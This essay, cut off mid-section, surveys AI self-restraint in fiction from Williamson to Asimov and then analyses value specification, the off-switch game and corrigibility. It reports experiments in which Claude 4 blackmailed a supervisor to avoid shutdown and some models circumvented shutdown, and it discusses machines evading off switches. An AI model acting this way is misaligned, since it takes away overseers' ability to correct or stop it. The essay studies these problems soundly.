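# AI restraint and self-limitation in speculative fiction

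## Kinds of limit on fictional machines

Speculative fiction has described thinking machines since at least Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in its most familiar plots the machine rebels or takes over. Fewer stories are about machines that hold back, such as a computer that stops redesigning itself, a mind that could govern people but leaves them alone, or a robot that switches itself off. The machines' motives include despair at human conduct and respect for human freedom. One motive relates directly to a problem in real AI research. Nobody knows how to tell a machine exactly what humans value, so a powerful machine that acts on a partial account of those values may do great damage while trying to help.

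### Two orders that went wrong

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) describes machines with no restraint of this kind. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers. A rival firm opens there, staffed only by small black robots called humanoids, which are all controlled by one great brain on a distant planet. They act under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They ask Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for their service. When he says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, the humanoid in his office tells him that he has no choice. People no longer need to care for themselves, so the Directive does not allow it. Later he drives into cross traffic, and another humanoid politely explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will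 soon have a humanoid driver.

*Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) lists some of the further prohibitions. Underhill's wife may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Kirkus Reviews says that in *The Humanoids*, Williamson's novel-length sequel, the robots forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who resist, which leaves them content. Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. He tries to destroy their central brain and fails, and they operate on him too. At the end Underhill sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

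The humanoids in Williamson's story appear to work as designed. Aberystwyth University groups the story with E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a society comes to depend completely on machines that then break down, although the humanoids never do. Decades later, Williamson said the feeling behind the story probably came from his early childhood on an isolated ranch. The adults guarded him so closely from its hazards that he felt trapped, but he could not hate them for it because he loved them.

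In "How the World Was Saved", a comic tale by Stanisław Lem from *The Cyberiad* (1965), the constructor Trurl builds a machine that can make anything whose name begins with n. His envious friend and rival Klapaucius tries to show it up. He asks for Nature and gets a yard full of quarrelling naturalists, then asks for Negative and gets antimatter. When he orders the machine to do Nothing, it sits still, and Trurl declares the order fulfilled. Klapaucius objects that he meant an active, universal nonexistence, so the machine begins to remove things from the world, first those beginning with n and then anything at all. It stops when Klapaucius screams at it, but by then several kinds of thing have vanished for good, including the zits and the worches that used to adorn the sky. The machine can restore only what begins with n, and offers him nausea and narrow-mindedness instead. In the story,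 these losses explain the black emptiness between the stars.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) mentions a fear often expressed in science fiction, that an AI might take a "treacherous turn" and act against the interests of its human operators. Trurl's machine and the humanoids cause disasters without turning on anybody. Both disasters are failures of *value specification*, which means stating what people value precisely enough for a machine to act on it safely.

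Klapaucius's machine misread an order. He wanted to win an argument and didn't want the universe to end, but the machine took a sentence he spoke for effect as a description of what he wanted. The mistake is odd because the machine's first reading was harmless and Klapaucius talked it out of it. The humanoids, by contrast, understood Sledge's words roughly as he intended. He really did want machines to keep people from harm, but the humanoids carried out his order more thoroughly than anybody could bear.

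One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a clearer sentence would have helped. Klapaucius's machine could have prevented the misunderstanding by asking whether he wanted it to destroy everything or was only trying to win an argument. It is much harder to find a sentence that would have saved Sledge. He could have added exceptions to the Directive for cooking, driving and sad novels, but he would still have left out whatever the humanoids prohibited next, because people accept danger for the sake of many things and the Directive mentions none of them.

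Sledge could have ranked obedience above protection. The Directive requires the humanoids to serve, obey and guard people, with no rule for when these duties conflict, and as Stoddard observes, the duty to guard overrides the duty to obey in practice. But Sledge had a reason not to put obedience first. His own scientific discovery had led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he designed the humanoids so that no human could misuse them. Humanoids that always obeyed could have been used in another war, which was the kind of harm he was trying to prevent. He therefore seems to have faced a real dilemma rather than written a careless rule.

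Stoddard also compares the Directive with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require robots, in order of priority, not to harm people, to obey them, and to preserve themselves. He finds that nearly the same assumptions lead to opposite conduct. In a later appreciation, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard reads Williamson's story as a reply to Asimov that looks at his helpful robot from another angle rather than returning to the older tale of the hostile robot.

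The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* draws a related distinction between two problems with trusting machines to guide people to a better world. The "getting started" problem is that somebody has to tell the machines what to look for, precisely enough to be confident that they will find it, when people are confused about their own ideals and communities disagree. Klapaucius has this problem. The "destination" problem is that people who let such machines guide them might sacrifice their autonomy. The two problems may be less separate than they look. Underhill loses his autonomy to the humanoids, but he loses it because nobody wrote autonomy into the Directive. If Sledge had known how to state the worth of autonomy, and how much danger it justifies, the humanoids would have guided people to a different destination.

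In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer raises a problem that neither story addresses. He imagines humans who try to align themselves with ants, which would mean doing what the ants want by the ants' own concepts rather than taking good care of ants as humans understand it. People similarly hope to specify to AI systems what is important. Sledge had the words for what he left out, but Conitzer worries that human concepts may be too limited to provide any useful guidance.

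### What counts as self-limitation

Unlike the humanoids, Trurl's machine carries out an order more slowly than it could. It makes Nothing piece by piece, though it could have done so in a single stroke. It later explains that if everything had vanished at once, the machine included, nobody would have remained to say that it had carried out the order and was an efficient and capable machine. Its motive is vanity, but the world survives only because the delay gives Klapaucius time to take the order back.

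This is a small and not very admirable case of *self-limitation*, a machine's own choice to be less capable, slower, less active or absent when it could be otherwise. One can sort such cases by who sets the limit, what it applies to, and why.

Limits on fictional machines differ mainly in who or what sets them. An *imposed limit* is set by designers, law or physics, not chosen by the machine. Trurl's machine also has an imposed limit, since it cannot go beyond what Trurl programmed and so cannot make sodium, even under the Latin name natrium. Its decision to dismantle the universe slowly reveals a little about its character, but its failure to make sodium reveals nothing.

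The condition "when it could be otherwise" excludes behaviour that looks like restraint but occurs only because the machine cannot yet act. The humanoid that stops Underhill after his traffic offence does not punish him or take the wheel. It requests that he drive safely, and adds that the request holds for a temporary emergency while the humanoids' service is incomplete. They do not yet have a driver for every car, and when they do, Underhill will never drive again.

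As for what a machine can limit, four things cover most of the fiction.

- *Capability* is how able the machine is. The supercomputer in Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) treats each further enlargement of its own mind as a leap into the unknown.
- *Pace* is how fast it grows or acts. *Deceleration* is self-limitation of pace, and Trurl's machine is an example. Pace can also have a limit that nobody chose: in Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), artificial creatures acquire judgement only through years of experience with the people who raise them.
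- *Intervention* is how far it directs human affairs. *Non-intervention* means declining to direct other people's lives while keeping the power to do so. The Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vast AIs that run a whole civilisation, mostly treat its citizens this way.
- *Presence* is whether it stays involved with people at all. *Withdrawal* means ending that involvement by leaving, falling silent or shutting down. The Machines that manage the world economy in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) have phased themselves out by the time of his later story "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), and several androids in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019) destroy themselves.

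The categories overlap, because a machine that shuts down also gives up its capability. The best way to classify a case is by what the machine was trying to give up.

Outward behaviour misleads most easily about why a machine holds back, because different motives can look the same from outside. The machine may doubt that it understands what somebody wants and so let that person decide, which is *deference*. It may also hold back because it wants applause, or out of concern for its own future. *Self-improvement*, a machine's redesign of itself or its successor to be more capable, raises the *successor problem*: the mind that makes the change cannot be sure that the improved version will keep its values.

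The motive matters because it determines when the pause ends. Trurl's machine wanted Klapaucius to concede that it was everything its maker had claimed, told him to hurry up, and stopped when he gave in. If he had been too proud to concede, it would have finished the job in under a minute, by its own estimate. A machine that went slowly so that people could correct it would presumably have stopped earlier, when Trurl first said he hoped nothing bad would come of this.

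### Limits that others impose

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the limit is legal. An agency called the Turing police monitors AIs and will destroy any that tries to make itself smarter. The AI Wintermute spends the novel recruiting humans to break the restraints that keep it from merging with a second AI. Its compliance until then is forced, so it is not an example of self-limitation.

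Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) moves the limit back to before the machine exists. Long before the novel opens, a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad did away with thinking machines, and a religious commandment now forbids anyone to make one "in the likeness of a human mind", on pain of death. The rule binds human makers, and no machine remains to accept it or resent it. The reason that Herbert supplies is also unusual. A character explains early in the book that men once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, and that this only let other men with machines enslave them. What she fears is the owner of the machine. (Butler's Erewhonians, who banned machinery a century earlier in fiction, feared that the machines themselves would outgrow them.)

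In Peter Watts's *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* (2018), the designers impose the limit. The book belongs to a series that began with "The Island" in 2009 (Letson, 2018, *Russell Letson reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts*). A computer runs a ship on a voyage of millions of years, and its builders deliberately kept it simple because a cleverer machine might have drifted from its mission over that time. They sent a human crew, asleep for most of the journey, to supply the cleverness. The computer keeps to its mission, as its builders wanted, and so it obstructs the crew members who come to want something else. Keeping a machine simple may stop it from changing its goals, but it doesn't make those goals right, and it probably also leaves the machine unable to reconsider them.

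In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), Harold Finch has built a surveillance system, the Machine, that identifies people who are about to be involved in violence. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Finch wanted to prevent it from becoming too self-aware, so he wrote a command that made it delete itself every midnight and restore itself 1.618 seconds later with only its core code and the "relevant numbers", which identify the people in its most serious cases. The reviewer at Mark Watches was appalled by the episode that reveals this, and wrote that Finch had basically killed the Machine every day and made it start over. The Machine got around the command by setting up a company and hiring an office full of people to record its memories and type them back in. When a virus later gave Finch the means to set the Machine free, it moved itself into the American electrical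 grid.

A machine that pays typists to undo its limit has plainly not chosen that limit. But if the freed Machine had reconsidered and kept deleting its own memories each night, would the limit then be its own?

There is a good argument that a limit instilled by a machine's makers still counts as self-limitation if the machine could now do otherwise, regardless of where the limit came from. Similarly, an adult who could easily lie but doesn't gets credit for being honest, even though his parents drilled that honesty into him.

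A limit can itself cause a machine to accept it. The Machine loses its memories at midnight and wakes with no record of any objection it made the day before, so its contentment is weak evidence of consent. Finch also wrote the core code that survives the deletion, and he could have written contentment into it. Williamson's story has a cruder version of the same problem. After the operation, Sledge announces that he is happy under the humanoids' care, and hardly any reader will take that as consent.

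So acceptance seems to count as choice only if the machine can lift the limit, knows it can, and has weighed the question with faculties the limit did not damage. Acceptance inside Finch's nightly cycle would fail this test. If the machine decided to resume the deletions after some time in the grid with its memories intact, that would probably pass, although an outside observer might have trouble telling the two cases apart. The best evidence is what a machine does once nobody can stop it, but anyone deciding whether to unlock the machine has to decide before that evidence exists.

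Put to the works above, the three questions give these answers:

| Work | Who sets the limit | What it limits | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson, "With Folded Hands" | Nobody | Nothing | The Directive makes no room for restraint |
| Lem, "How the World Was Saved" | The machine | Pace | To have a witness to its success |
| Gibson, *Neuromancer* | Law | Capability | Fear of AIs that improve themselves |
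| Herbert, *Dune* | Law and religion | Presence | Fear of enslavement by the machines' owners |
| Watts, *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* | Designers | Capability | Loyalty over a very long voyage |
| *Person of Interest* | Designer | Capability (memory) | Fear of self-awareness |
| Asimov, the Machines | The Machines, under the Three Laws | Presence | Dependence on them would harm people |
| Banks, the Culture novels | The Minds | Intervention | People's freedom to run their own lives |
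| Lem, *Golem XIV* | The machine | Capability | The next level of mind is unforeseeable |
| Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | The nature of learning | Pace | Judgement takes years of experience |
| McEwan, *Machines Like Me* | The androids | Presence | Despair at human conduct |

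## Whether unknown human values are a reason to wait

Williamson's humanoids acted on the Prime Directive immediately and everywhere, although it left out most of what people care about. It is tempting to conclude that they should have gone slowly. The argument behind that thought has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can fully specify what humans value.
2. A powerful machine that acts on a wrong specification does great harm.
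3. Waiting reduces that harm.
4. So a powerful machine should slow down.

This is roughly how we hope a powerful machine would reason. But people mean several different things when they call human values impossible to specify, and the case for waiting ranges from strong to almost nonexistent depending on which they mean.

### The case against a fixed specification

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an ordinary purchase. The buyer cares about price, safety, looks, reliability, sustainability and perhaps supporting a particular shop, and would think of more criteria given more time. Even someone who stopped at 24 would still have to score each product for elegance and decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. Heylighen adds that people rely on most of their values without noticing, so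 they leave them off any list. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold because he hadn't considered that he also valued being able to eat.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues more ambitiously against any fixed formal statement of values for a machine to optimize, whether a reward function, a list of written principles or a model of preferences learned from data. Spizzirri sees three old philosophical problems with this approach. One is David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". A record that someone picked option A over option B looks the same whether the choice expressed a deep commitment, a passing whim or a misreading of the question. Another is Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, the view that liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover.

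The last is what Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem, in which a capable machine changes the world and so changes what the words in its instructions mean. Suppose an assistant is told to obtain its users' consent, which at the time means their explicit approval. It then becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The instruction doesn't distinguish free consent from consent that the assistant has cultivated, because the people who wrote it didn't need that distinction at the time.

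Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues mainly that they undercut one another. The usual answer to Hume is to collect more data about behaviour, but if Berlin is right, the data will include conflicts that have no resolution. Others answer Berlin by keeping several values separate, but the machine still has to do one thing, and choosing it requires some weighting of those values. Spizzirri doesn't claim to rule out remedies that nobody has thought of yet. The argument also depends on Berlin being right, which philosophers still dispute.

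Even if one accepts the whole argument, it supports waiting only indirectly. Spizzirri blames *closure*, the point at which a specification stops responding to the people it concerns. If a machine's specification is frozen, running the machine at a tenth of the speed would presumably only delay the same outcome. Slowness helps if somebody revises the specification in the meantime, and what matters then is how much the machine changes the world between revisions. Spizzirri thinks even frequent revision falls short, because the machine still pursues a fixed target between updates. The paper instead calls for machines whose values and concepts are always open to revision. Nobody has built one, and Spizzirri concedes that the strongest objection to the paper is that "open specification" may be a placeholder for a solution.

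In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that the obstacle lies with the people who give the instructions, because a superintelligent AI would probably have options that no human has imagined and that human concepts would fit badly. Since no human can give an example of such an option, he writes imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the last, an engineer works on spaceships that will carry ants at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop at an accelerated rate. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would probably want this. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is even meaningful, because ants that could understand the proposal would no longer be much like ants. He grants that people may be able to understand the options of less extreme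 machines, with effort and help.

### Three meanings of "cannot be specified"

These writers agree that nobody can write human values down, but they disagree about what a machine could do instead.

Nobody can state human values in advance, but a machine might be able to learn them from what people say and do. Heylighen thinks language models absorb values along with knowledge as they learn statistical patterns from human writing. If he is right, the failure to write a complete list of values matters much less. But a model can absorb a value without acting on it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, though it had presumably absorbed a great deal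 of text about why blackmail is wrong. Heylighen himself thinks the real remaining task is getting such models to apply what they have learned.

Human values might be *unknowable*, meaning that no amount of evidence would settle what people want, or would want if they understood their options. The Council's ants are the extreme case. Berlin's pluralism would be a milder case. If liberty and equality have no common measure, a machine could search forever for the correct balance between them.

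Or values might be *unsettled*, because people are still forming them as they live. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may have no hidden preference for a machine to detect, and may form one only while deciding or after a few years abroad. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made a similar point in a 1984 passage that *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes at length. He wrote that "our goals themselves are ambiguous," though people like to think that they know what they want and merely can't express it.

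The difference affects whether a machine has reason to wait, and for how long. If values are learnable, it has reason to wait only until it has learned them, which might take a fast learner an afternoon. If they are unknowable, waiting will not reveal them. If they are unsettled, waiting can work, but only at the speed at which people live, and studying people harder would not speed it up. Similarly, the creatures in Chiang's novella cannot gain judgement faster than they gain experience.

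### How much harm a wrong specification does

Muehlhauser and Helm support the premise about harm with a thought experiment. An unstoppable "Golem Genie" announces that it will return in fifty years to ask for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe, permanently and without exception. They test the obvious candidates. A genie told to maximize pleasure fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience. A genie told to minimize human suffering kills everyone painlessly. A genie told to satisfy human desires may find it easiest to rewire people so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground.

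The genie does this much damage because it is very powerful, takes its orders literally and accepts no corrections. The premise is weaker if any of these properties is missing. In one of the golem stories that Muehlhauser and Helm mention, a literal-minded servant of ordinary strength polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper, which is only a minor loss. Heylighen questions the literalness, since a language model has also picked up a sense of what is relevant from human text. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often good enough for a tool that has a narrow task and human supervision. So the premise seems reliable only for machines that act on a large scale and whose mistakes nobody can undo.

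The genie also gives fifty years' notice. Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that this would be enough time to find a moral theory for it to enforce, because several thousand years of moral philosophy have not produced one that anyone should want enforced.

### What waiting is worth

A small calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose a machine could reroute a river to supply a town with water. It doesn't know whether the townspeople care more about the water or about the valley it would flood. It puts the probability that they would welcome the change at 0.7, in which case the work is worth +10 to them, and the probability that they would hate it at 0.3, in which case it is worth −20. Leaving the river alone is worth 0. The machine has four options:

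| Option | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act now | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Never act | 0 |
| Learn the truth first, at cost *c* | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − *c* = 7 − *c* |
| Ask a person who errs with probability *q*, and do as she says | 0.7 × (1 − *q*) × 10 − 0.3 × *q* × 20 = 7 − 13*q* |

Learning first is valuable because the machine can then drop the project in the bad case. It beats acting now as long as *c* is below 6, which is six times the project's average value. Asking beats acting now if *q* is below 6/13 (about 0.46), so even a person who does only slightly better than a coin toss is worth consulting.

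The result depends on how sure the machine already is, even if nothing about the townspeople changes. If it puts the probability of a welcome at 0.99, acting now is worth 9.7 and learning first is worth 9.9 − *c*, so it should learn first only if *c* is at most 0.2. It should consult a person only if she errs less than about 2 per cent of the time.

In this calculation, waiting is valuable only if the machine learns something. If it waits a year and learns nothing, it faces the same two probabilities as before, and acting is still worth 1, minus any loss from the delay. A machine that can never learn what humans value is in this position, so if it should still hold back, the reason must be something other than the value of information.

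It might come from comparing only the worst cases. The worst result of acting is −20 and the worst result of leaving the river alone is 0, so a machine that follows this rule leaves the river alone. But the rule ignores probability, and would forbid the project even if the chance of regret were one in a million. Often a machine can reach a cautious answer without it. If the townspeople's loss would be 200 instead of 20, acting now is worth −53 on average. Asking is then worth 7 − 67*q*, which beats doing nothing only if the person errs less than about a tenth of the time. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that agents giving extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer not to learn, because new evidence might mislead them. A machine built to be cautious in this way could therefore decline to ask.

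The other reason is that the decision belongs to the townspeople. It is their valley, and perhaps the machine should let them decide even if they are likely to choose badly. Underhill wanted to run his own business whether or not he would run it well. This reason doesn't depend on what the machine knows, so it still applies when the machine can't learn anything by waiting or has nothing left to learn. But it is a reason to stay out of other people's decisions rather than to work slowly, and it doesn't help when the people affected can't decide or disagree among themselves.

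### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same reasoning to explain why a machine might let people stop it. They start from the worry that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its own off switch. As one of them, Stuart Russell, puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. (Thorstad objects that a machine may have many goals at once, and that respect for what people want could be among them and outweigh the coffee.)

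The game has a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It can take an action without asking the human, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know *U*, the value of the action to her. She can't write *U* down for it and can only respond to the proposal.

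Suppose she is rational, so that she allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could fall on either side of zero. For the river, Δ is 7 − 1 = 6, the same 6 that the machine should be willing to pay for the truth. If the human lets the robot go ahead, the action was good for her; if she stops it, the action was bad for her and the robot is glad to have been stopped. A bolt of lightning that hit the switch would give the robot no such information, so it would have no reason to welcome one. Thorstad makes a related point with his dog, which would rather eat the unmentionable thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks.

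Real people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this. Their example is a self-driving car with an unaccompanied toddler on board, which would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The incentive becomes

Δ = *σ*² E[π′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

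Here π is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, π′ is the rate at which π rises as the action gets better for her, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is unsure and when her choices track her interests closely, and less reason when it has a strong opinion of its own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more unsure about human values than the evidence warrants makes it easier to correct, but it then does less good, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax". He argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high one, and leaves open whether it is worth accepting.

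The game is a good argument for deferring to people, but deferring does not have to take long. If the robot gets its answer in a second, it can act in the next one. The result supports slowing down only where people need time to work out their answer.

Current language models may not reason like the robot. Neth notes that nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to a rule for maximizing expected value. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the models were told to allow it, the figure fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Two researchers at Google DeepMind later found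 that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. This suggests that many of the models were unsure what the experimenters wanted, and an order to stop is useful evidence only if the machine can tell that somebody means it.

### When deference breaks down

Deferring to people can be the worse choice even when they are fairly reliable. Neth imagines an assistant, Rob, who could book an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answers are always right. But if the answer Rob hears is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, perhaps because Alice deceives herself or Rob mishears her, he does better to book without asking.

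Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a more serious problem. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) The theorem assumes that the machine's picture of human values is uncertain but otherwise sound. Carey supposes instead that a programmer has got a plus or minus sign wrong in one machine out of ten. Each machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human. The faulty machine counts the −50 as +54, so it prefers the risky action whatever the human does, and carries on when she orders it to shut down. It may correctly infer her situation from the order, but it still values the outcomes wrongly, so further evidence doesn't help. The −50 outcome happens in 5 per cent of plays and lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the best possible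 outcome of 2 can make up.

Carey then tries some repairs. If the machine must obey a shutdown order regardless of its own calculations, the human can get an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid receiving the order if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound machines shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the machine would lose by stopping works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch brings it a slight gain. These results matter to the argument for waiting because people most need an off switch when the machine is wrong about them, and a machine that is wrong in this way has no reason to obey it.

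*Fully updated deference* is a problem even for a machine without such a fault. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a machine that believes people know something about its goal that it doesn't. It could let them shut it down, but it would serve its goal better by observing them until it had learned everything they could teach it, and then proceeding alone. A machine that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now. In the river example, once the machine knows that the town wants the water, acting is worth 10, and asking a person who errs once in a hundred times is worth 9.9. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) simplifies the dispute to an AI that resolves to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour, and whose only uncertainty is which colour that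 is.

Doubt that can't be resolved doesn't give the machine a reason to wait either, because it averages over the possible goals. In the article's example, a machine can't tell whether the true goal is paperclips or staples, so it fills half the universe with each. Averaged over the two goals, this probably scores better than anything people would have done. A machine facing unknowable values therefore need not become humble and may go ahead with its best compromise.

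*Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that fully updated deference is a weaker objection than many people think. The post does not go so far as to recommend machines that are unsure of their goals, since that approach may have other problems that nobody can solve. A commenter clarified that uncertainty alone does not keep a machine correctable once it has all the evidence, so somebody still has to design a way of learning values that arrives at the right ones. Many researchers had hoped that a correctable machine would spare them that task. The commenter's point seems right, and it means that the end of deference is not always a bad sign. A machine that has learned what people value can stop asking them and do little harm, though they lose their say. A machine that is confident in the wrong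 values has the same fault as Carey's machine.

If people have not yet made up their minds, however, the machine can't finish learning what they think, because part of the evidence doesn't exist yet. It would have a lasting reason to keep consulting them, but it could also hurry them towards answers that suit it. Neth mentions the worry that Rob has an incentive to change Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and Spizzirri's assistant does something close to that by carefully cultivating consent. So a machine that waits for people to settle their values must also avoid deciding those values for them.

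### The cost of doing nothing

Conitzer's memoirs are mostly about the harm that restraint can cause. In one, the humans have no limits on their methods and too simple a goal. They breed anteaters on vast farms and drop them beside ant colonies for the satisfaction of killing the anteaters. Four of the other memoirs describe rules that might prevent this. In one, humans do only the tasks that ants understand. They build bridges and spear anteaters, and when a disease strikes, they keep building while colonies collapse. In another, humans may study disease but may not act on theories beyond the ants' understanding. In a third, they can only give the ants information, and they cannot explain infection to them. In the fourth, they may act on what they know if the ants would recognize the action. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies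 die.

The river calculation left out this harm by setting the value of doing nothing at 0. Suppose the town is short of water and doing nothing is worth −5. Learning first is then worth 5.5 − *c*, which beats acting now only if *c* is below 4.5. Asking a person is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than 30 per cent of the time, down from 46. If doing nothing is as bad as the worst result of acting, learning first is worth 1 − *c*, which is worse than acting now whenever *c* is above 0. Muehlhauser and Helm note that even a rule never to harm humans can fail when every available action, including inaction, harms somebody.

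The conclusion that a powerful machine should slow down is therefore probably too broad. The argument is much stronger for irreversible actions when the delay will teach the machine something or give people time to decide. Conitzer's humans could have tried the antifungal on a single colony to see whether the ants lived.

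## Asimov's robots and the good of humanity

A machine that only has to avoid harming people might not seem to need a full account of what they value. Isaac Asimov tested that idea in robot stories that he wrote over some fifty years. His robots follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out together in "Runaround" (1942):

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
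2. A robot must obey human beings, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

Because the First Law outranks the others, a robot's behavior depends heavily on what it counts as harm. Herbie, the robot in "Liar!" (1941), can read minds and counts hurt feelings as harm, so he lies to spare people's feelings. He tells Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist who appears in many of the stories, that the colleague she loves is in love with her. He also tells an ambitious mathematician that the director has resigned and named him as successor. When Calvin discovers the lies, she takes revenge by confronting Herbie with a dilemma. Two of her colleagues want to know what manufacturing mistake made Herbie telepathic, but they would be humiliated to hear the answer from a robot and frustrated if he withheld it.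 Herbie cannot avoid hurting them, and his mind collapses permanently.

Herbie is right that humiliating people harms them, but he seems to count only the hurt he can read in a mind at the time, so he misses the greater hurt Calvin feels once she learns the truth.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots work beside people who are briefly exposed to weak gamma rays. The exposure is too short to harm the people, but the robots rush in to rescue them anyway, and the rays ruin the robots' brains. The managers therefore obtain some robots whose First Law forbids them to injure people but doesn't require them to prevent harm. Calvin thinks this is a terrible idea, because such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it. The modified Law would allow both steps, even though together they would kill him.

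The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in *Superintelligence* (2014) how a robot should weigh physical pain against ugly architecture or social injustice. He adds that if the First Law covers small risks, a robot will never act on the Second, because it can always do something to make harm to somebody very slightly less likely.

In *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), the father of a girl with a robot nursemaid reassures his wife that a robot would stop working altogether long before a fault could alter its First Law. The makers are treating breakdown as a safety device, which is adequate as long as nobody needs the robot to keep working.

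### A robot that goes in circles

In "Runaround", two men named Powell and Donovan are reopening a mining station on Mercury, and the equipment that shields them from the sun is running out of selenium. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool several miles away. Hours later they find him running round the pool in a wide circle and singing bits of Gilbert and Sullivan.

Powell works out that Donovan gave the order casually, so it has only a weak effect on Speedy. Because Speedy was expensive, his makers gave him an unusually strong Third Law. Gases near the pool would corrode him, so the closer he gets, the more strongly the Third Law drives him away.

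Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the order pulls Speedy toward the selenium pool with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 10/*r*, where *r* is his distance from the pool in miles. The two are equal at 5 miles. Farther out, the order is stronger and he approaches. Closer in, the danger is stronger and he retreats, so he circles the pool at 5 miles. An order twice as strong would bring him to 2.5 miles, but still not to the selenium. When the men increase the danger by using oxalic acid to produce more of the gas, Speedy retreats only until the two are balanced again.

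The Laws as written should have prevented this. They rank obedience above self-preservation, so a robot that followed the ranking strictly would have walked into the gas. Speedy's brain instead weighs the Laws against each other, so a strong danger can outweigh a weak order. His makers sensibly designed him this way because a strictly obedient robot would destroy itself whenever somebody gave it a thoughtless order. But this design also allows an order and a danger to balance each other, which could not happen under a strict ranking.

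Speedy holds back from danger, but his delay lacks the value that waiting had in the river example. He learns nothing as he runs, so he is no better placed to decide on his hundredth lap than on his first. He also doesn't know that the men will die without the selenium, because nobody has told him. Powell breaks the deadlock by walking out into the sunlight, where he will die unless Speedy rescues him. The First Law then overrides the other two, and Speedy comes to his senses at once.

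### The Machines that ran the economy

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when four huge computers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. Mathematicians built a brain that could help design a better one, and after ten such steps they had the Machines, which nobody can check in detail any more. War and unemployment have ended, but then small things start to go wrong. There is too much steel, a canal in Mexico falls behind schedule, and a food plant in China lays off workers.

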